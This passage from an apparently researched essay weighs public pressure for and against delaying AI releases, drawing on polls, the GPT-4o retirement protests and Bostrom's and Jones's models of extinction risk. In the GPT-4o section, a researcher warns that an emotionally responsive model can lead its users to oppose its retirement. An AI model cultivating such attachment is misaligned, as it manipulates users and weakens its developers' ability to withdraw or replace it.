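The worry also predates the latest models. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of Americans who said they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and has barely changed since. AI improved enormously in the three years after 2023, but the public did not become much more excited or more worried, so one more impressive model might not change many minds about waiting.

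The public seems less worried about foreign rivals than the White House is. In the September poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). President Trump had opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. If one developer had no rivals, that argument would no longer apply, but most of the public's reasons for caution would remain.

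### More eager countries

People in Asia and Latin America are more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America, who are more nervous, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries. On average across those countries, excitement and nervousness are almost equally common, and many people feel both.

Gallup's results are more positive. In 34 of the 37 countries it polled, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

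This split matters for a joint project like MacAskill's. Of its nine founding countries, only Japan and South Korea are in Asia, and none is in Latin America. The governments that could vote on releasing a model would therefore mostly answer to nervous publics, while many of the more eager people would live in countries that could only buy access. Public demand for an early release might come mainly from outside the project.

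Public enthusiasm for AI is a poor predictor of government policy. American voters are among the more worried about AI, yet their government has pushed hard for faster development.

### What people would give up for a delay

None of the questions about pace included what people would give up if AI developed more slowly. Someone who says AI is developing too fast may be thinking of their job and still want a better cancer drug this year. They may also have no view on whether one developer should test a finished system for six more months.

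Fox News pollsters asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage the risks, and developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. But the pollsters gave rivalry with other countries as the only reason for speed, so we can infer little from the answers about what voters would give up for a cure or a higher income.

Public support can fall quickly when a poll mentions a cost. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 37 percent of Americans said they would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell by more than a third, to 23 percent, if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it would add $50.

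Support for delaying AI might be just as fragile. A survey experiment could test this by describing the same six-month delay to randomly chosen groups. The pollster would tell one group nothing about the drawbacks, a second that hospital queues would stay long, and a third that patients with a particular disease would wait longer for a drug. The differences between the groups' answers would show how much each benefit mattered to them. None of the polls above did this, so the 64 percent who say AI is developing too fast are best understood as wanting a slowdown if it had no drawbacks.

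The closest evidence on real delays comes from medicine, and it is mixed. Families demanded Elevidys back within days, but the AstraZeneca pause seems to have made people warier of vaccination. This may be because the families had no other gene therapy, while most people waiting for a vaccine could take a different one.

People who expect AI to do a lot of good don't necessarily want it sooner. In the Annenberg survey, 43 percent of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country thought the government had regulated it too little, according to ScienceBlog.

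### Worried people who use AI anyway

ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). A February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults found that 49 percent used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, as reported in AInauten's *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). About a quarter used them every day, according to Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

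Americans' personal use of AI grew quickly between April and November 2025. The share who used it daily rose from 14 to 21 percent, and the share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 percent, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Young adults are the heaviest users, but almost half of them expect AI to harm society.

People can use AI every day and still want its development to slow down. Someone who gives up ChatGPT loses a useful tool and has no effect on how fast OpenAI works, so she can sensibly keep using it and still vote for a rule that slows every developer down.

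Usage also shows what people think of the models they already have, but it gives little evidence of how long they would wait for the next one. It does show how many people would notice if a developer took a model away, and OpenAI saw in August 2025 how they might react.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Users posted petitions and complaints within hours. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), and brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

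*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts, from only 381 accounts, that used the hashtag #keep4o in the first nine days. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent described work that depended on it. One person who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal "a huge blow". Users in Japan had similar complaints. One quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the old model to a friend and asked OpenAI to let people choose it again.

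Lai also found that people who described losing their choice of model were more likely to complain in terms of rights, and concluded that being forced to switch helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. People who write about lost choice tend to write about rights too, because the ideas are closely related, and a study of posts at one moment can't establish which came first.

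Competition probably helps explain why OpenAI gave in so quickly. Its paying customers could cancel and switch to a competitor, and one user whose post Lai collected wrote that it might be time to get used to Google's Gemini. OpenAI (2026) later said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but OpenAI went ahead. It still had many competitors, so competition alone can't explain both decisions. The main difference was how many people still used the model. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had made its newer models warmer and easier to customise.

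The 0.1 percent figure understates demand for GPT-4o. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February, according to CTV News, so 0.1 percent could have been about 900,000 people. The total also included free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. From September 2025, Wu notes, ChatGPT could also move people to another model during sensitive conversations, regardless of which model they had selected.

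OpenAI also gave about two weeks' notice this time, whereas in August the model had disappeared on the day its replacement arrived. Developers could keep using GPT-4o through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), though Wu reports that the version ChatGPT users knew best left the API four days later. A developer without competitors could copy most of this by adapting its new model to what people miss and retiring the old one when few still use it.

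Some of the demand for GPT-4o may have come from the way the model behaved. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If so, a developer would create part of the pressure on itself and would find a warm, agreeable model much harder to withdraw than a dull one, even if the agreeable model were less safe.

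### Why taking something away provokes more anger

Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than an equal missed gain. In an experiment reported in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave some students a mug and asked how much money they would take to part with it. Other students had no mug and chose between receiving one and receiving cash. Both groups would end up with either a mug or money, but the typical owner wanted $7.12 to give up the mug, while the typical chooser wanted $3.12 to take cash instead of one.

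Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated that people weigh a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as a gain of the same size. Suppose an AI system is worth 100 points to a user who complains about anything that feels worse than 150. If the developer never releases the system, she misses a gain of 100 and doesn't complain. If the developer releases it and then withdraws it, she is still left without the system, but the loss feels like 225 and she complains.

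*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) argues that people can feel a loss when they don't get what they expected, even if they never had it. If a developer promises hospitals a system by March and misses the date, the hospitals may therefore complain as if it had taken the system away. A developer that wants time for testing would do better not to announce a release date until the tests are finished, though governments paying for the work would probably insist on one.

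Loss aversion is only part of the explanation for the GPT-4o protest. Users who lose a model also know what it did for them and may have spent months building their work around it. They can find each other easily because they use the same product. None of this is true of people waiting for a new model. Lai also draws on the theory of reactance, which holds that people resist when someone openly restricts a freedom they had. These other explanations all predict that a withdrawal will cause more trouble than a delay, even if people don't feel losses more strongly than equivalent gains.

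The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a service that gets worse. Customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. If there were only one AI developer, its users would have only voice, so more of them would probably complain, but they could not threaten to leave.

### Small groups and large majorities

A majority that prefers delay can easily lose to a small group that wants release. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a policy benefits everyone whether or not they helped to win it, each person is tempted to leave the work to others. This temptation is weaker in a small group whose members each have a lot at stake.

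Suppose a six-month delay would cost each of 5,000 patients $10,000 and give each of 100 million other people a reduction in risk worth $2. The delay would cost the patients $50 million and be worth $200 million to everybody else, so it is a good idea on balance. But a patient with $10,000 at stake has good reason to travel to the capital and confront a minister, while hardly anyone will write a letter over $2. The minister hears only from the patients and concludes that the public wants the system released.

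The #keep4o protest fits this pattern, since 381 accounts wrote nearly four posts each while hundreds of millions of other users wrote nothing. Most of those others probably didn't care which model they used, so there may have been no majority against bringing GPT-4o back. A majority clearly does want AI to slow down, but it has no obvious party to vote for. In the September poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

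This could change if one party took up the issue. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told ScienceBlog there were "real potential rewards" for whichever party convinced the public it had the right approach. Those rewards would give a politician a reason to do the organising that individual voters won't do for $2 each.

### Two lawsuits with opposite aims

Small groups can also make themselves heard through the courts, because a lawsuit needs only a few plaintiffs. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government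 for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not have to wait for an exemption.

On 12 November, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

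The nonprofits are much closer to majority opinion than the subscribers are. They also show one way around Olson's problem, since an organisation with permanent staff can act for people who would never organise themselves. But courts don't decide cases by how many people agree with the plaintiff, and both suits depend on laws written with other industries in mind.

The subscribers' suit would make little sense against a single developer, which has no competitor to make an agreement with. Customers might instead accuse it of abusing a monopoly, unless the law that created the monopoly protected it. A joint project created by treaty could be even harder to sue, because international organisations often have immunity from national courts. People on both sides would then have to take their complaints to the member governments.

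### The votes against data centres

Voters who wanted less AI construction won nearly all of the local ballot measures on data centres held on 3 November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

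In these towns, the opponents had the most at stake. A data centre's neighbours pay for it through their bills and breathe the air around it, while people who use its AI may live anywhere and won't notice if the company builds it in another county. The neighbours could also see what they stood to lose. Once a measure was on the ballot, people could oppose the project just by voting, so even those with little at stake could take part.

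The results don't mean that most Americans oppose data centres. In the Politico poll, supporters of a local data centre outnumbered opponents by 37 percent to 28 until the pollsters mentioned higher bills. Campaigns against data centres mention bills constantly, and activists are more likely to call a vote in places where people are already angry. Many people who voted against a data centre presumably also use ChatGPT.

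A public vote on releasing a finished AI system would be different, because the system's risks would be spread thinly across the whole population, while patients who wanted it would have the strongest reason to campaign. The cautious majority might still win, since a mildly worried person's vote counts as much as a desperate patient's. But no government has proposed deciding a release this way, and the minister who would decide instead is far more likely to meet desperate patients than mildly worried people.

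## How much waiting costs, and for whom

Desperate patients may persuade a minister whether or not they are right. A developer without rivals should give way to demand once the delay from further testing harms people more than the testing protects them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out when that happens. He considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and counts only the interests of people alive now.

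Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who introduced many people to the dangers of AI, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching one (roughly, releasing it to everyone) to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but she will not live long without it.

### Launch now or never

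The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, everyone's yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, and never launching gives them 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

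This tolerance for risk comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If it added one year, the threshold would be 2.4 percent. A system that shortens hospital queues is probably closer to the one-year case.

People may also not value a longer life in proportion to its length. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled the rest of their life or killed them. Bostrom allows for this in some of his models by raising the number of years to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. If we treat the life expectancies as certain lifespans, this lowers the 97 percent threshold to about 93 percent and the 33 percent threshold to about 26 percent. But under this assumption, a person with 40 years left would still accept a coin toss between death and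 slightly more than 102 years, which many people would surely refuse.

### How long to wait

A developer can also launch later, after safety work has reduced the risk. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch, m1 the rate after a successful launch, and p the probability that a launch today would kill everyone. Safety work lowers this probability for later launches at a rate k, so if k is 0.1, it falls by about a tenth each year.

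Waiting has three effects, each expressed here per year of waiting:

- The risk falls by kp. A successful launch gives each person 1/m1 years, so this is worth kp/m1 years.
- People live through the waiting time, which is worth one year.
- A share m0 of people die. Each loses a 1 − p chance of 1/m1 years, so the cost is m0(1 − p)/m1 years.

Waiting pays while the first two effects outweigh the third:

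kp/m1 + 1 > m0(1 − p)/m1

Multiplying by m1 and rearranging gives:

p > (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k)

The developer should launch when p falls to the value on the right. Bostrom's appendix expresses the same rule as a waiting time. If the risk starts at p0, the best wait is (1/k) × ln[p0(m0 + k)/(m0 − m1)] years, or zero if that is negative.

With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and k = 0.1, the developer should launch when the risk falls to about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it takes about 9.5 years to fall that far. (Under Bostrom's "10 percent a year", the risk falls by exactly a tenth each year, so k is about 0.105 and the wait is 9.4 years.) About a fifth of the people now alive would die during the wait. Life expectancy would nevertheless be about 900 years, compared with 700 if the developer launched immediately.

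Faster safety work does not always mean a longer wait. If the risk halved every year, the best wait would be 3.9 years, because the work would soon be done. If it fell by only 1 percent a year, it would be best to launch immediately, because the deaths during a wait would outweigh the gain in safety.

Caring less about the distant future can lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on how good life would be after launch. In the appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the wait in this example is 10.4, 11.3 or 12.5 years if people discount future years at 1.5, 3 or 5 percent. But if life after launch would be twice as good, the same discount rates give waits of 7.7, 6.7 and 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

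The model's estimate of how much the average person loses by waiting is probably too high. In the model, everyone has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. In reality, about 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. That is 0.8 percent of the population, and it is lower because most people are young and will not die for decades. At that death rate, the rule gives a threshold of about 7 percent and a wait of about 20 years. The death rate would rise as people now alive grew older, so the best wait would be somewhat shorter than 20 years, but still much longer than 9.5 years.

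### Who would press for an early launch

The best date depends on how long a person has left. With the same rate of safety progress and a starting risk of 50 percent, the rule gives:

| Years left without superintelligence | Risk at which the person should want a launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 14% | 13 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 20 | 33% | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 50% | Less than a month |
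| 5 | 66% | None |

If the developer waited 9.5 years to suit the average person, someone expected to live ten more years would have a 39 percent chance of surviving until the launch. Their life expectancy would be about 440 years, compared with 700 if the developer launched immediately. They would have good reason to protest the delay, even though an immediate launch would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone.

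A healthy 20-year-old, by contrast, already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so he would lose almost nothing by waiting another year except a year of the better life that might follow. He should want the developer to keep reducing the risk at least until he starts to age.

Bostrom expects poor and unhappy people to favour an earlier launch too, because they have less to lose. The evidence on illness is less clear. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. He uses it to show that old people still value living longer, but it also suggests that many sick people value the life they have almost as much as a healthy one. Illness alone might therefore not make them willing to risk it, and having little time left is a stronger reason to do so.

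Family ties reduce the conflict. A grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren may want to hurry for hers. Bostrom thinks these feelings roughly cancel out.

A government could decide between the groups by giving extra weight to those who are worst off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom thinks this would usually bring the launch forward, since sick and poor people have the most to gain from it. But if a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life, young people have the stronger claim, and the launch should come later because they do better by waiting. Bostrom rejects this view because superintelligence might remove the illness and loneliness that make old age unattractive today.

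People with little time left to live would therefore demand release most strongly, and they would do so years before the date that suits most people. They would be acting rationally, as many AIDS patients were when they demanded unproven drugs. A developer can't conclude from such protests that it has waited too long, because on these assumptions they would begin on the first day of waiting.

### A short pause once the system exists

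The conflict is much smaller if safety work is unusually productive. Bostrom expects this just after a developer has built the system, because researchers can then test the system itself instead of its predecessors, and use it in their work. He assumes very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and much slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

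Suppose a developer wants six more months to test a system that has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and this risk is falling by 90 percent a year. After six months, the risk would be 6.3 percent. The average person, with 40 years left, would have a 1.2 percent chance of dying during the pause, but the safer launch would raise their life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,300. People with ten years left would also gain, and only those with about three years or less would do better with an immediate launch.

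If progress then slowed to 10 percent a year, another six months would lower the risk only from 6.3 to 6 percent. That reduction would no longer justify another 1.2 percent chance of dying, so the developer should launch. The decision depends on how much safer the next few months would make the system, and a developer could explain this to ministers each time it asked them to wait.

Testing also gives the developer information about the system's risk. In another of Bostrom's models, the initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, an average of 50 percent. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. If safety did not improve in the meantime, one pass would lower the developer's estimate to about 20 percent and one failure would raise it to about 80 percent. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer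 if it keeps failing.

A promised launch date, like NASA's for the space station, would prevent the developer from following this policy. As Bostrom points out, tests are worth doing only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

A developer could also reduce the harm from waiting by using the system internally to find treatments and releasing those treatments before the system itself. If this halved the death rate, the launch threshold in the earlier example would fall from 19 to 10 percent and the best wait would grow from 9.5 to almost 16 years. Bostrom doubts that a system just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and take time to reach most of the world. Still, patients might be more willing to wait for the full system if they were already getting drugs it had helped find.

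### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then take care over its launch, much as MacAskill's joint project would. But Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

Some of the risks of waiting depend on competitors. Work could move to less careful countries or secret military programmes, countries could cheat on an agreement, and talk of a pause could intensify the race between them. A developer with a secure monopoly would avoid most of these risks. But governments might need a powerful system of control to protect that monopoly, and Bostrom fears that such a system could lead towards totalitarianism.

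Pausing has other dangers even without a competitor. If a pause comes too early, people may think it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a long pause, so AI capabilities might jump dangerously when it ended. A pause could also cause a recession, or leave people exposed for longer to threats that better AI would have helped them manage.

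Bostrom also worries that a pause might never end. He finds a pause more attractive when a leading developer uses up its lead over competitors, partly because such a pause ends when one of them catches up. A developer without competitors has no such limit. The people in charge could keep deciding to launch a little later. Or they might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, even as old and sick people died and others became old and sick. Bostrom thinks endless delay is more worrying with a single dominant developer or an international body that has wide discretion over timing.

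Demand from patients and voters could partly replace the limit that competitors would otherwise put on how long a developer delays. It would be an inaccurate guide to the right release date, because the people with the most to gain would push for release too early for everyone else. But a developer that had to answer them would find it harder to postpone a launch year after year without showing that the extra time was making its system safer.

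### People who are not yet born

All of this leaves out future generations. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considers what a utilitarian who counts future lives as much as present ones should want. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would lose humanity at most 1 percent of a billion-year future. For this utilitarian, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

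On this view, the timing rule gives a much longer wait. Individual deaths no longer matter much, because other people will replace those who die, so m0 becomes the yearly chance that something else wipes out humanity before the launch. Suppose this chance is 0.1 percent and a successful launch would remove it. With k still 0.1, the developer should wait until the risk from launching falls to about 1 percent, which takes 39 years if the risk starts at 50 percent.

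Bostrom's two papers are consistent. He wrote in 2003 that someone concerned only with existing people would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that destroyed humanity. The 2026 paper works out that balance and leaves future generations for later work. Future generations can't lobby governments, yet whether to count them matters more than almost any number in the model.

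### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, thinks Bostrom should not have set future generations aside. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which a writer makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom could encourage people to rush towards superintelligence, then tell his critics that he was only exploring one moral view.

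Bostrom does write that his analysis supports no particular policy on its own. He also recommends caution at the final stage, which the charge of "full speed ahead" in Häggström's title does not reflect. Häggström finds the idea of an immediate launch at a 95 percent risk especially shocking, but it follows from the basic model only if safety work is making no progress.

But Häggström has reason to worry about how people will use the paper. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarised it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". In the next line, he added that a pause might make sense at the very end. A minister who wanted an early release could easily quote only the heading.

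Häggström's second objection is that years of life are a poor measure of what people want. Many care about their descendants, or about humanity's survival, and would give up some of their own life expectancy for it. He expects most people to reject even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey for this, and the polls in which most Americans called AI development too fast did not cover such a trade. Bostrom acknowledges that people's stated preferences may differ from what is good for them according to his model, but a democratic government would have to respond to those preferences.

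The third objection is about consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers the medical standard of informed consent but finds that it does not transfer well, because nobody could carry out any large project if every person had a veto. He proposes elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

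MacAskill's project would fall far short of this standard. Its nine founding countries contain less than a tenth of the world's people, and their governments could approve a launch without asking anyone else. But requiring a majority to agree would let healthy people make the dying wait. Consent would make the decision more legitimate, but the interests of the healthy and the dying would still conflict.

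Häggström also points out that small risks add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI. If a developer took that risk with each new AI system, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Bostrom's model has a single launch, but demand would return with every new system, so a developer that released under that pressure each time would need a limit on the total risk.

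### How much risk growth can justify

Governments have mostly wanted growth, better services and scientific results from AI, not lifespans of 1,400 years. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction such benefits could justify. He first supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone.

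On these numbers, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly consumption. Americans currently value a year of life at $250,000, about six times their yearly consumption of $40,000. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should use the AI until the ratio reaches ten and then stop.

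How soon this happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, the ratio rises so slowly that people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 percent richer and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1, the limiting ratio would be five. The ratio for Americans is already higher than that, so they should not use the AI at all.

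In a second model, people face the whole risk at once, when they start using the AI. Jones calculates the largest risk they should accept:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because people soon get nearly all the benefit that money can bring. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, justifies much more risk, because longer life does not lose its value in the same way and people are trading one risk of death for another. A minister who wants an early release to raise productivity therefore has a much weaker case than one who can show that it would save many lives.

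Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Bostrom's basic model does too. Jones notes that many people feel extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

The thresholds also apply only when nobody can make the AI safer. Jones writes that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses. Corrected code from August 2025 shows that some pause is best for certain settings.

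Jones's later paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) estimates the monetary value of reducing this risk. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If six months of testing reduced the risk by one percentage point, Americans would lose far less than that in growth over the first few years. Jones also estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, so governments have accepted large economic losses for safety before.

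Rich and poor people should disagree about AI for growth, much as old and young people should disagree about AI for longer life. If γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 2 percent, the average American should reject the AI, but anyone who consumes less than about $34,000 a year should want to use it, at least for a while. Most people in the world consume less than that. In a joint project like MacAskill's, rich founding countries might therefore want to wait, while poorer countries, with little or no say in the decision, would have better reasons to ask for an early release.
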